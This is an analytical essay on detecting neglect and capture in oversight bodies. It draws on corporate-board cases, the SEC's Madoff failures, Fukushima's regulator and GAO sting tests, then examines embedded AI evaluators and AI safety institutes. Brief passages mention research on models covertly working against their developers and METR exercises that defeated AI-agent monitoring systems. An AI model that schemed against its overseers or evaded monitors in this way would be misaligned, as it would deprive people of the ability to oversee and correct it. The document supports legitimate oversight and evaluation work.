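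*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), a case about the aircraft maker, sets out two ways to establish such a claim. Shareholders can show that the directors "utterly failed" to set up any system for reporting problems, or that they had a system and consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, the directors must have known that they were not doing their duty, so carelessness is not enough. The judge in the original Caremark case called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

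Blue Bell, a company that makes only ice cream, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three customers died. A lower court dismissed the shareholders' claim, but Delaware's Supreme Court revived it in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019). According to the complaint, Blue Bell's board had no committee on food safety, no rule requiring managers to report on it, and no schedule for discussing it. Managers had passed on some favourable news about food safety but withheld much worse reports. According to Midpage's summary of the ruling, *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, the board's minutes contained no discussion of repeated positive tests for listeria.

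Boeing's shareholders made very similar allegations after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019. The aircraft had new software that pushed the nose down when a single, unreliable sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The board had five standing committees, and none of their charters mentioned aircraft safety. The Audit Committee handled risk but concentrated on finance and production. Engineers and managers reviewed safety concerns in an internal group that had no way to report to the board. According to three people who were present when the directors approved the aircraft's development in 2011, none of the directors asked how its larger engines would affect safety.

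The opinion contains enough dates to make a log of the months after the first crash.

| Date | Days since first crash | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | 0 | The first crash kills 189 people |
| 5 November | 7 | The chief executive sends the board a half-page email calling the aircraft safe |
| 13 November | 15 | He tells the board that a newspaper report about undisclosed software is false |
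| 23 November | 25 | The board holds an optional call, with no minutes |
| 16–17 December | 48 | At its first formal meeting since the crash, the board allots five minutes to a legal memo that covers it, among other matters |
| 25 February 2019 | 119 | The board puts off any investigation of its own, pending the regulators' inquiries |
| 10 March | 132 | The second crash kills 157 people |
| 4 April | 157 | The board sets up a committee on aircraft safety |
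| 28–29 April | 181 | The board discusses the 737 MAX for about two and a quarter hours |
| 6 May | 189 | The new committee makes the board's first formal request for information about the causes |

Hindsight is most likely to distort how we read the entries from before the first crash. An engineer asked in 2015 whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, but engineers on any new aircraft ask many such questions. The entries from the months between the crashes are better evidence, because by then any director could see that a new aircraft had crashed.

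The board lacked information largely because it neglected to ask for it. The directors' best defence is that the chief executive misled them, and he did leave out important facts. But a board can order managers to report to it, and this one had set up no regular reports on aircraft safety and asked for none after the crash.

Much of the case rested on what the records lacked. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) notes that the court thought it reasonable to infer that evidence clearing the directors did not exist if it was missing from the documents Boeing had produced. That inference is fair when a company has handed over its board's papers and has every reason to include the helpful ones, but an outsider who has seen no minutes from an AI company's board cannot make it.

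Neither ruling found the directors liable. At this stage of a case, judges assume that the shareholders' specific allegations are true and ask whether they would be enough to support a claim. Boeing's directors then settled for $237.5 million, JD Supra reported, so the allegations against them were never tested at trial.

### How little a board must do to pass

A board can avoid liability even if its compliance system works badly. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), shareholders sued the directors of AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The bank had a compliance department and an officer in charge of the reporting, and the board received regular updates. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal because the system existed and the directors had no clear sign that it was failing.

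The lower court in the Blue Bell case reasoned in the same way. According to JD Supra, it held that the complaint raised doubts about whether the board's reporting system was effective, not about whether one existed. Blue Bell did follow some of the FDA's food safety rules, but the Supreme Court held that this did not show that the board itself had any system for monitoring food safety. The decision made the standard slightly stricter, since managers' compliance with outside rules no longer counts as oversight by the board.

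The legal test is therefore useful mainly when a board fails it. If an AI company's board has no committee responsible for model safety, never schedules time to discuss it and has no minutes that mention it, an investigator can be fairly confident of neglect. But a board that has the committee, the meetings and the minutes may still be neglectful, since a court would probably excuse a committee that meets every quarter even if its members don't understand model safety.

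AI systems add a further difficulty because their use can change after a board has approved them. Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI* gives the example of a model that a company adopts to summarize documents and later uses to rank them. The approval is still on file, but nobody has reviewed the new use. So an investigator reading the minutes should also check whether the company still uses the system for the purpose the board approved.

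### Which way the mistakes lean

A log can show that a body repeatedly failed to act, but neglect and capture can both explain that. In principle, a captured body's mistakes mostly favour those it oversees, while a neglectful body's mistakes favour no particular side.

An incident log alone is a poor way to tell capture from neglect, because nearly every safety problem that a body misses saves the developer trouble, whatever the reason for the miss. The investigator also needs to count mistakes that hurt developers, such as lost applications, pointless delays and demands for documents they have already sent.

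Suppose a review panel receives 60 requests from developers, such as to approve a launch or lift a condition, and 60 complaints about developers. If it is late with 18 of each, it is probably neglectful. If it is late with two requests and 30 complaints, capture becomes more plausible. A split that uneven would happen by chance less than once in a million times if lateness had nothing to do with who benefits.

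The cause may still be innocent. Complaints often take longer to investigate than requests. Developers also call when an approval is late, whereas a member of the public who complained may not know there was a deadline. A lazy panel that attends to whoever calls would produce the same pattern without favouring anyone on purpose. To check, the investigator can compare requests and complaints of similar difficulty, and see whether complaints move faster when the complainant's lawyer calls every week.

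### A stricter standard for capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought that scholars diagnosed capture too quickly. They proposed that anyone alleging it should first define the public interest in a way that others can challenge, then show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. The accuser should also provide evidence that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it.

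Suppose a panel's charter bars the release of any model that gives usable help with biological weapons. Over two years the panel starts to accept weaker safeguards, and emails show that a developer asked for this while offering two members consulting work. That evidence would meet the standard. Without the charter, critics could allege capture whenever they disliked a decision. If the panel's decisions hadn't changed, the developer's offer might have failed. And without the emails, new tests showing a lower risk might explain why the panel relaxed its demands.

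Other definitions are much broader. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes one from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó that covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. Under that definition, a company that won over a regulator with a sound safety argument could count as having captured it. The article also argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. These are good reasons to look for capture at an AI oversight body, but they apply equally to bodies that have resisted it.

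The most serious objection to Carpenter and Moss concerns intent, because members of an AI safety board could lean towards developers without anyone having tried to influence them. They may have studied with the developers, worked at the same companies, and come to share their view of which risks matter. In a chapter of the same book, James Kwak called a related process "cultural capture". He argued that regulators may adopt an industry's views because they identify with its people, look up to them, or know them socially.

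The public does suffer either way, but intent matters for the remedy. A ban on consulting work will do little to change a board whose members sincerely agree with the developers, while appointing people from other backgrounds might help. An investigator who finds that a board consistently favors the developers can report that as established and treat the question of intent separately.

### The Madoff inquiries

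Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. When he confessed in December 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, had been receiving complaints about him for 16 years.

*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009), given to the Senate by the SEC's inspector general, summarizes what went wrong. His office searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people. It found that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff, some more than once, and knew of two articles that questioned his steady profits. The agency had carried out three examinations and two investigations.

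| Inquiry | What prompted it | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Examination and investigation, 1992 | Suspicion that an associate of Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme | Staff wanted the records of an independent securities depository, but got them from Madoff |
| Two examinations, 2004–2005 | A hedge fund manager's complaint and another firm's internal emails | One team drafted a request for independent trading data and never sent it. In the other, an assistant director learned that an account Madoff had named showed no trading, and did not follow up |
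| Investigation begun in 2006 | A complaint listing about 30 warning signs | Staff learned that Madoff had held no options on a date they asked about, and took no further steps |

The SEC never confirmed with an independent party that Madoff was trading at all. Kotz concluded that a competent inquiry would have uncovered the fraud.

Numerous private firms looked at the same warning signs at the time and decided that investing with Madoff was unwise, although they had no power to demand documents. Other investors did put money in, some of them because the SEC had examined Madoff and found no fraud. Madoff used the examinations to reassure people who hesitated. A neglectful overseer can therefore leave people worse off than if there were no overseer.

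The important mistakes all helped Madoff, but that is weak evidence of capture, because the same would be true of almost any record of a single fraud. Mistakes that helped nobody are better evidence. In 2005, two SEC offices were running nearly identical examinations without knowing about each other, until Madoff told one team that the other already had the information it wanted. This duplication suggests neglect, since an agency trying to please Madoff would probably not have asked him for everything twice.

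Kotz found no evidence that financial or personal ties had influenced the inquiries, or that senior officials had interfered. He had looked in particular at an SEC official who later married Madoff's niece. An inspector general works inside the agency, so his findings call for some caution, but Kotz criticized his colleagues' competence so harshly that he seems unlikely to have been protecting them. Carpenter and Moss's standard requires evidence of action by the industry, and that evidence is missing here.

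A shared outlook did play a part. Madoff had served on SEC advisory committees and was famous on Wall Street. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Kotz told senators the investigators had been "too trusting" and that many people "just didn't believe Madoff could be running a Ponzi scheme". So the SEC was mainly neglectful, and its respect for an eminent man made the neglect worse. Kotz was considering remedies that fit that diagnosis, including better training, a record of why staff did or did not act on each complaint, and a rule that examiners must check some trades with an independent party when someone alleges fraud.

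### Japan's nuclear regulator

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three of its reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up an inquiry that held more than 900 hours of hearings and interviews with 1,167 people. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

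The main regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). It belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The evidence against it meets Carpenter and Moss's standard fairly well:

- **Public interest.** A 2006 guideline set out how well plants should withstand earthquakes, and NISA told operators to check their plants against it. This is a usable definition because officials wrote it before the accident.
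- **Shift.** The checks were due by June 2009. TEPCO moved its own deadline to January 2016, and NISA let it. By March 2011 TEPCO had made none of the required reinforcements to the three oldest reactors. NISA also told operators that they need not plan for a total loss of power, and then asked them to write the justification for this.
- **Action and intent.** The power companies lobbied through their trade federation to delay or weaken new rules. They wanted to avoid lawsuits and costly changes to reactors already in operation.

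The request for a justification is the strongest evidence, because it would have been improper even if no tsunami had come. The inquiry obtained the proof only by using its legal powers, after asking NISA several times and getting no response. NISA had also kept no records of its discussions with TEPCO about tsunami defences. An outsider counting NISA's published decisions would have found no trace of the request for a justification or the discussions.

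But capture was only part of the explanation. The inquiry thought it had resulted from NISA's lack of expertise, since a regulator that can't analyse a risk itself has to rely on the operator's analysis. It also described officials who had committed themselves to the idea that nuclear plants were safe, which is closer to a shared outlook than to bribery or threats. And from 2010 the regulators began to favour binding rules on severe accidents, which the companies lobbied to delay. They would have had less need to lobby if the agency had been fully captured.

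Four years before the Fukushima accident, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) examined NISA at the government's invitation, sending ten experts from nine countries for six days in June 2007. After the accident, The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) reported that the IAEA had advised Japan in 2007, and again in 2011, to ensure that its regulator was independent.

The experts' report, IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), is much milder. It called NISA "effectively independent" of the government's energy agency, to which it was attached, and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. Its recommendation on NISA's status was to clarify how NISA's role differed from that of the Nuclear Safety Commission, a second safety body. It also praised NISA for investigating major events thoroughly and making operators act on the lessons.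 The later account makes the warning sound clearer than it was, which is a good reason to base incident log entries on the original documents.

Japan also did little with some of the advice it received. A Japanese regulator said in 2016 that the 2007 mission had raised a problem with inspections that Japan never acted on, according to Phys.org's *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016). An article from Japan's atomic energy society (AESJ) noted that the review had been limited in scope and that the government had not applied for the follow-up visit.

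Japan replaced NISA with a new regulator in 2012. IAEA (2016) stated that the new body had demonstrated independence and transparency. This is encouraging, but it carries less weight because the IAEA was also reassuring about NISA's independence in 2007.

### Research on capture in AI policy

Research on AI policy has so far produced better evidence of how companies try to influence policy than of what their influence changed. In the most direct study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about what capture would look like and how companies might bring it about. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which questions policymakers consider. Seven mentioned a form of cultural capture, in which officials defer to people of high status in the industry. The experts worried mainly that capture would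 lead to weak rules or none.

Seventeen interviews are enough to list channels to investigate, but not to show how often companies use each one or whether it works. The experts may also have been repeating one another's impressions.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looks for a shared outlook in the public record of six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. It sorts the statements into themes to find which ideas about AI dominated, with particular attention to ideas that present the industry's interests as everyone's. This method can detect a bias that nobody intended, which Carpenter and Moss's standard would leave out. But it covers only what people said at one subcommittee's hearings, and senators may share an idea with the industry because they reached it independently or because it is true.

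Undisclosed interests are easier to establish. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that one prominent policy proposal did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. Readers should have known this, but it doesn't prove that the proposal would have been different without those five.

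None of these studies measures whether an AI oversight body's decisions shifted, which Carpenter and Moss would require to show capture. To measure that, a researcher would need a series of comparable cases, such as the safeguards an institute or board demanded for similar models over several years, and a record of who lobbied it and when. For most of these bodies, outsiders don't even have a list of cases.

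## Testing the body with planted cases and outside inspection

A hospital's backup generator can seize without anyone noticing until the power fails or someone tries to start it. Engineers call this a hidden failure, and they guard against it by running standby equipment on a schedule. An oversight body that seldom needs to object can fail in the same way. An investigator can test it by sending it a planted case, which has a known fault, and seeing whether it objects.

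### How often to test

Suppose a body falls asleep at a rate of f per year and someone tests it every T years. The chance that it falls asleep between one test and the next is roughly f × T. On average this happens halfway through the interval, so the body sleeps for half an interval before the next test exposes it. It is therefore asleep and undetected for about fT/2 of the time. That approximation runs too high when tests are far apart, and the exact formula is:

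Share of time asleep and undetected = 1 − (1 − exp(−fT)) / (fT)

With f at 0.2, a body stays awake for five years on average.

| Time between tests | Approximate share (fT/2) | Exact share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 year | 10% | 9% |
| 3 years | 30% | 25% |
| 10 years | 100% | 57% |

If four serious issues arise each year and the body is tested every three years, about one issue a year will reach it while it isn't working. Testing it every year reduces that to about one every two or three years.

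The formula assumes that an awake body is equally likely to fall asleep at any time, and that only a failed test wakes it. It also assumes that a test always exposes a sleeping body and that somebody repairs the body immediately. The last two assumptions are optimistic. If a test exposes a sleeping body only half the time, yearly tests leave it asleep about 23 percent of the time, nearly as much as with perfect tests every three years. If yearly tests are perfect but replacing the members takes six months, the figure is about 17 percent, and if nobody acts on a failed test, the body stays asleep.

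Nobody has measured f for AI oversight bodies, so 0.2 is only an illustration. But an investigator who thinks boards tend to become neglectful within a few years should want to test them at least yearly.

### GAO's fake medical study

In the United States, researchers need a review board's approval before they can test an experimental drug or medical device on people. Some boards are private companies, independent of the researchers. In *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz (2009) told Congress how investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had tested three of these companies.

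The investigators invented a device company whose address was a mailbox, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a study of a device to help women heal after surgery. The device had no proven test history and resembled several that the FDA gives as examples of "significant risk". They made the study plan deliberately vague.

Two boards sent back so many questions that the investigators gave up. One asked for the results of animal tests mentioned in the plan, and the other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. A member of one board later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

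The third board asked for minor edits, such as a consent form in simpler language, and then approved the study unanimously. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The board had accepted a false statement that the FDA had cleared the device, though a search of the FDA's public database would have shown it was false. It had not seen any results from the animal tests.

This board had looked active and respectable. It had approved drug studies for major pharmaceutical companies, and a government website listed it as the reviewer in more than 70 declarations researchers had filed to qualify for federal funding. It advertised a "triple check" for quality, but also its speed. An investigator who counted its visible output would have had little reason to worry.

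ProPublica identified the board as Coast IRB, a Colorado company, and quoted its statement that it had relied on its members' professional credentials and was now reforming its reviews. But in April 2009 Coast announced that it would close once other boards had taken over its studies, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

GAO also tested the health department, HHS, by registering a fictitious review board with it and then naming that board in an application from the fictitious device company. HHS approved the application, although the law required it to consider whether the board was adequate. A real company asked the fictitious board to approve a new site for trials involving invasive surgery.

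When GAO told HHS officials the results, the officials said that three employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month and did not check whether the information was true. The office's director said that assessing the boards would take more staff, but officials added that they wouldn't consider more checks worthwhile even with more resources. A planted case can show that an office missed something, but GAO needed these interviews to learn why.

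The test of the three boards is weak evidence about review boards in general. One of the three approved the study, so the true share of boards that would have approved it could be anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The investigators also chose boards whose initial paperwork looked less burdensome, so these three may have been laxer than average.

Even the two stricter boards did not question the researcher's CV or medical licence, though they might have done so later. An investigator who plants several faults in one case should score each separately, because a board can be good at spotting dangerous research and poor at spotting fraud.

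Routine inspection could not have made up for the lack of such tests. GAO later counted about 2,300 review boards in the United States and found that one HHS agency aimed to do only three or four routine inspections a year. At four a year, that agency would need about 575 years to visit them all. Other inspections shorten the gap between visits, but it would have to be far shorter for the test-interval formula to give a reassuring result.

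### Repeating the test

A second round of tests can show whether a fix worked. GAO has retested the licensing of radioactive materials, which companies use in equipment such as industrial gauges. In 2007 it reported applying for licences through two fictitious companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted one licence within about a month, and GAO withdrew the other application after state officials said they would visit.

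The commission then tightened its checks on unfamiliar applicants. In another round of tests, which GAO reported in 2016, regulators refused two of three fictitious companies and licensed the third. One approval in three attempts is too close to the earlier one in two to show whether the checks had improved, but it does show that they had not closed the gap. GAO published another undercover test in 2022, but it concerned sellers of the material, so its results can't be compared with those of the licensing tests.

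### How much a few planted cases prove

If a board catches all ten of the planted cases it receives, we can rule out only miss rates above about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A board that misses 26 percent of such faults still has about a 5 percent chance of catching ten in a row, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. To rule out a miss rate above 5 percent, the board would have to catch 59 in a row. A company board that reviews ten models a year could not handle that many in a reasonable time.

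An investigator who only wants to know whether the board is asleep needs far fewer cases. In the earlier calculation, a working body caught 80 percent of issues and a sleeping one caught 5 percent. A sleeping body is therefore 4.75 times as likely as a working one to miss a planted case of average difficulty, so one miss is about as informative as two years of silence in the main example. A working body is 16 times as likely as a sleeping one to catch the case. If the investigator starts with a one in three chance that the body is asleep, one miss raises that to about 70 percent and one catch lowers it to about 3 percent.

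A captured body may spot a fault and approve the case anyway. To test for capture, the investigator can plant some faults that would be cheap for the company to fix and others, equally easy to spot, that would delay a launch. Suppose the body objects to nine of the ten cheap faults but only three of the ten that would delay a launch. If the cost to the company made no difference to the body's decisions, a gap at least this large in this direction would arise by chance in about one in a hundred such tests.

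The investigator should also include a few sound cases. Otherwise a board that objects to everything would get a perfect score.

A planted case given directly to the board doesn't test the referral process, so a board that is sent too few cases may still pass easily. To test referral, the investigator has to give the case to the staff who decide what the board sees. For the pathogen committee at HHS, that would have meant sending a borderline proposal to a funding agency and waiting to see whether it reached the committee.

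### Consent, wasted effort and recognisable tests

GAO did not ask the review boards for permission, but it was investigating for Congress. Most investigators need consent, because a private critic who sent a board forged documents could break the law and would give the board a good reason to distrust outsiders.

A board can consent to being tested without ruining the test. For example, it can agree in January to receive two planted cases during the year without learning which ones they are. Airport security uses a similar method. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, and screeners know that this happens but not when. Someone outside the board should keep a sealed record of each planted case and reveal the record before the board's decision affects a real product.

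The board may have a good reason to refuse a test, such as a legal duty to act on every warning it receives. Refusing without a reason is mild evidence against the board, since a board confident in its work has less to fear from being tested.

Planted cases also take time that the board could spend on real ones. If a board and its staff spend 60 hours on each of ten models a year, two fictitious models add 120 hours, or 20 percent. Putting one false figure into a genuine safety report and correcting it before the vote takes less time. Even that may be too much for a body with very few cases. At the pathogen committee, one planted case a year would have outnumbered the real ones.

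Rare cases are also easier to recognise as tests. Suppose a board catches 20 percent of real faults, but recognises half of the planted cases and catches all of those. It will catch about 60 percent of the planted cases, three times its true rate. The investigator can ask members afterwards which cases they suspected, and can compare the hours they spent on planted and real cases. Old cases make good material because they contain the untidy detail that invented ones lack. For instance, an investigator could give the board the safety file of a model whose faults came out after release, with names and dates changed, provided the members don't remember the episode.

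If members read every case more carefully because they expect a test at any time, the test becomes less accurate but the board improves, and most investigators should be happy with that.

### METR's staff at Anthropic

An investigator who cannot plant a case may still be able to send an inspector to read the files. How much the inspector learns depends on time and access. The IAEA's 2007 review of Japan's nuclear regulator suggests this, since it lasted six days and reached a mild verdict. In autumn 2026, two AI companies began admitting outside evaluators for longer periods.

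In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access so that they could check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and training. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started to receive this access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

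METR publishes its own results. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can redact non-public information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. That reason is plausible for a study of research methods, but readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

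METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell which conclusions have published support, which they could not do if a company removed material without saying so.

How much readers can check varies with the subject. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions.

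The access has already revealed a disagreement that outsiders could not have found on their own. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

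METR had also read a private version of the August report. The public version stated that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two, described this as more likely too high than too low, and added that a factor above two was plausible. The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out the uncertainty. Only an inspector who sees both versions can catch this kind of omission.

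Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for the job. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. It also quotes METR's disclosure that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Kwak would expect cultural capture under these conditions.

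Gyges wrote before the six evaluators arrived. METR has since publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold and told readers how much evidence was missing, which a thoroughly captured evaluator would probably have avoided. The objection about authority still stands, and the best test of it will be whether METR keeps its access after publishing something that costs Anthropic a great deal of money.

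### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of employee-level access in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors later that month, including time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, named four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

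The terms differ considerably, even among the four.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models, including how far they speed up its research | Six staff with employee-like access | METR publishes, and Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Six staff for four months, with limits on what they can see | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
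| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), then its monitoring | Records and saved versions of the model from that run | OpenAI's general principles ask for time to fix problems first |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well the company's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with selected models and tests | One report, on released models only, from which OpenAI can request redactions |
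| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Researchers working within the company | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

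That rule could keep rumours out of a report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence an inspector most needs when the files are incomplete. An inspector bound by Apollo's rule might have struggled to publish anything about the unrecorded talks between Japan's nuclear regulator and TEPCO.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's restrictions. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined. Transluce takes no payment for the work, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

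Many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agreed and thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work for OpenAI, though he welcomed the choice of assessors. On the published terms, the critics are right about access, because Apollo and Transluce get limited material for limited periods, while METR's arrangement at Anthropic is meant to continue. A narrow assignment can still usefully answer a narrow question. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027.

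### Whether anyone inspects the board

None of these assignments covers the oversight body itself. The evaluators examine models, training, tests and monitoring, and METR also reviews Anthropic's risk reports. METR's public list of its work up to early November 2026 includes no review of a company board, committee or trust.

Researchers have not put much pressure on companies to add one either. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter. These would cover, at a minimum, the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls on those agents, and the alignment of models. The board is not among these priorities. Amodei's promise that evaluators would check "commitments" could include commitments about the board, but METR has not yet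 published an assessment of that kind.

Inspectors could reasonably start with the models, which could cause harm, but someone must also act on the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about AI development. When a board has the power to stop a release, an inspector must examine the board to learn whether it uses that power when it should.

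Companies have already accepted demanding tests of other safeguards. In separate exercises in 2026, METR staff spent three weeks trying to defeat parts of the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents, and found new weaknesses in both. These exercises resemble planted cases, except that they test monitoring software instead of a board. A company that allows them would struggle to argue that two planted cases a year would be too disruptive for its directors.

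Transluce's agreement may unintentionally produce something similar. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. The committee will therefore hold a document whose contents and delivery date are known. If the report describes a serious weakness in OpenAI's tests, an outsider can ask what the committee did about it and how long that took.

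The arrangement has two weaknesses as a test of the committee. Findings about internal-only models will reach the committee but not the public, so outsiders cannot check how the committee handles them. An evaluator who may need the committee's help in a dispute also has a reason not to criticise it.

A proper inspection of a board would compare what employees knew with what the directors saw. METR's team at Anthropic already has access to much of what employees knew. For the August risk report, an inspector would also need the papers sent to Anthropic's directors and to the trust that appoints some of them. The inspector could then check whether either group had seen the private estimate, with its doubts, before the company published the more confident version, and whether anyone had asked about the difference.

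## Assessing AI safety institutes

Outsiders can check more about AI safety institutes than about company boards, because governments fund the institutes, legislators ask questions about them, and most of them post their work online. The British and American institutes both test leading models before release, but in 2026 only the British one has published much about models from American companies.

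### Powers, money and access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the government's science and technology department. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it has also signed partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It gets access to some models before release, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which it reported on in November 2025. The main weakness in AISI's position is that a company that disliked its results could presumably stop sending it models.

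The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the department's description of it as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both later names refer to the same unit, so this section uses CAISI for both.

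The US AI Safety Institute's mission changed along with its name. According to NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, the renamed body makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and guards against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by other governments. Because CAISI's remit now includes helping the industry, it is harder to tell whether the industry has captured it.

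CAISI has little money. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. IFP, an American think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and considers that too small for its tasks. Congressman Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, thought it probably needed close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Even the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January 2026 that CAISI could use more resources.

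It has also lacked steady leadership. ABC News reported that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director. Other staff have left too.

CAISI had plenty of cases until at least the spring. By 5 May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, dated the same day, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let CAISI test models before release. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what a model can do, including things it would normally refuse to do.

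### Counting what they publish

The table below counts posts on each institute's website, sorted into categories based on their titles and summaries. For AISI, it covers every blog post from 11 December 2025 to 26 October 2026. For CAISI, it covers every entry on NIST's list of updates from after the September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models to 24 November 2026.

| Type of post | AISI | CAISI |
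|---|---|---|
| Results for named models | 5 | 4 |
| An incident in the institute's own tests | 3 | 0 |
| Other research, benchmarks and trend reports | 22 | 3 |
| Software tools and guidance | 7 | 3 |
| Partnerships, grants and other news | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 46 | 14 |

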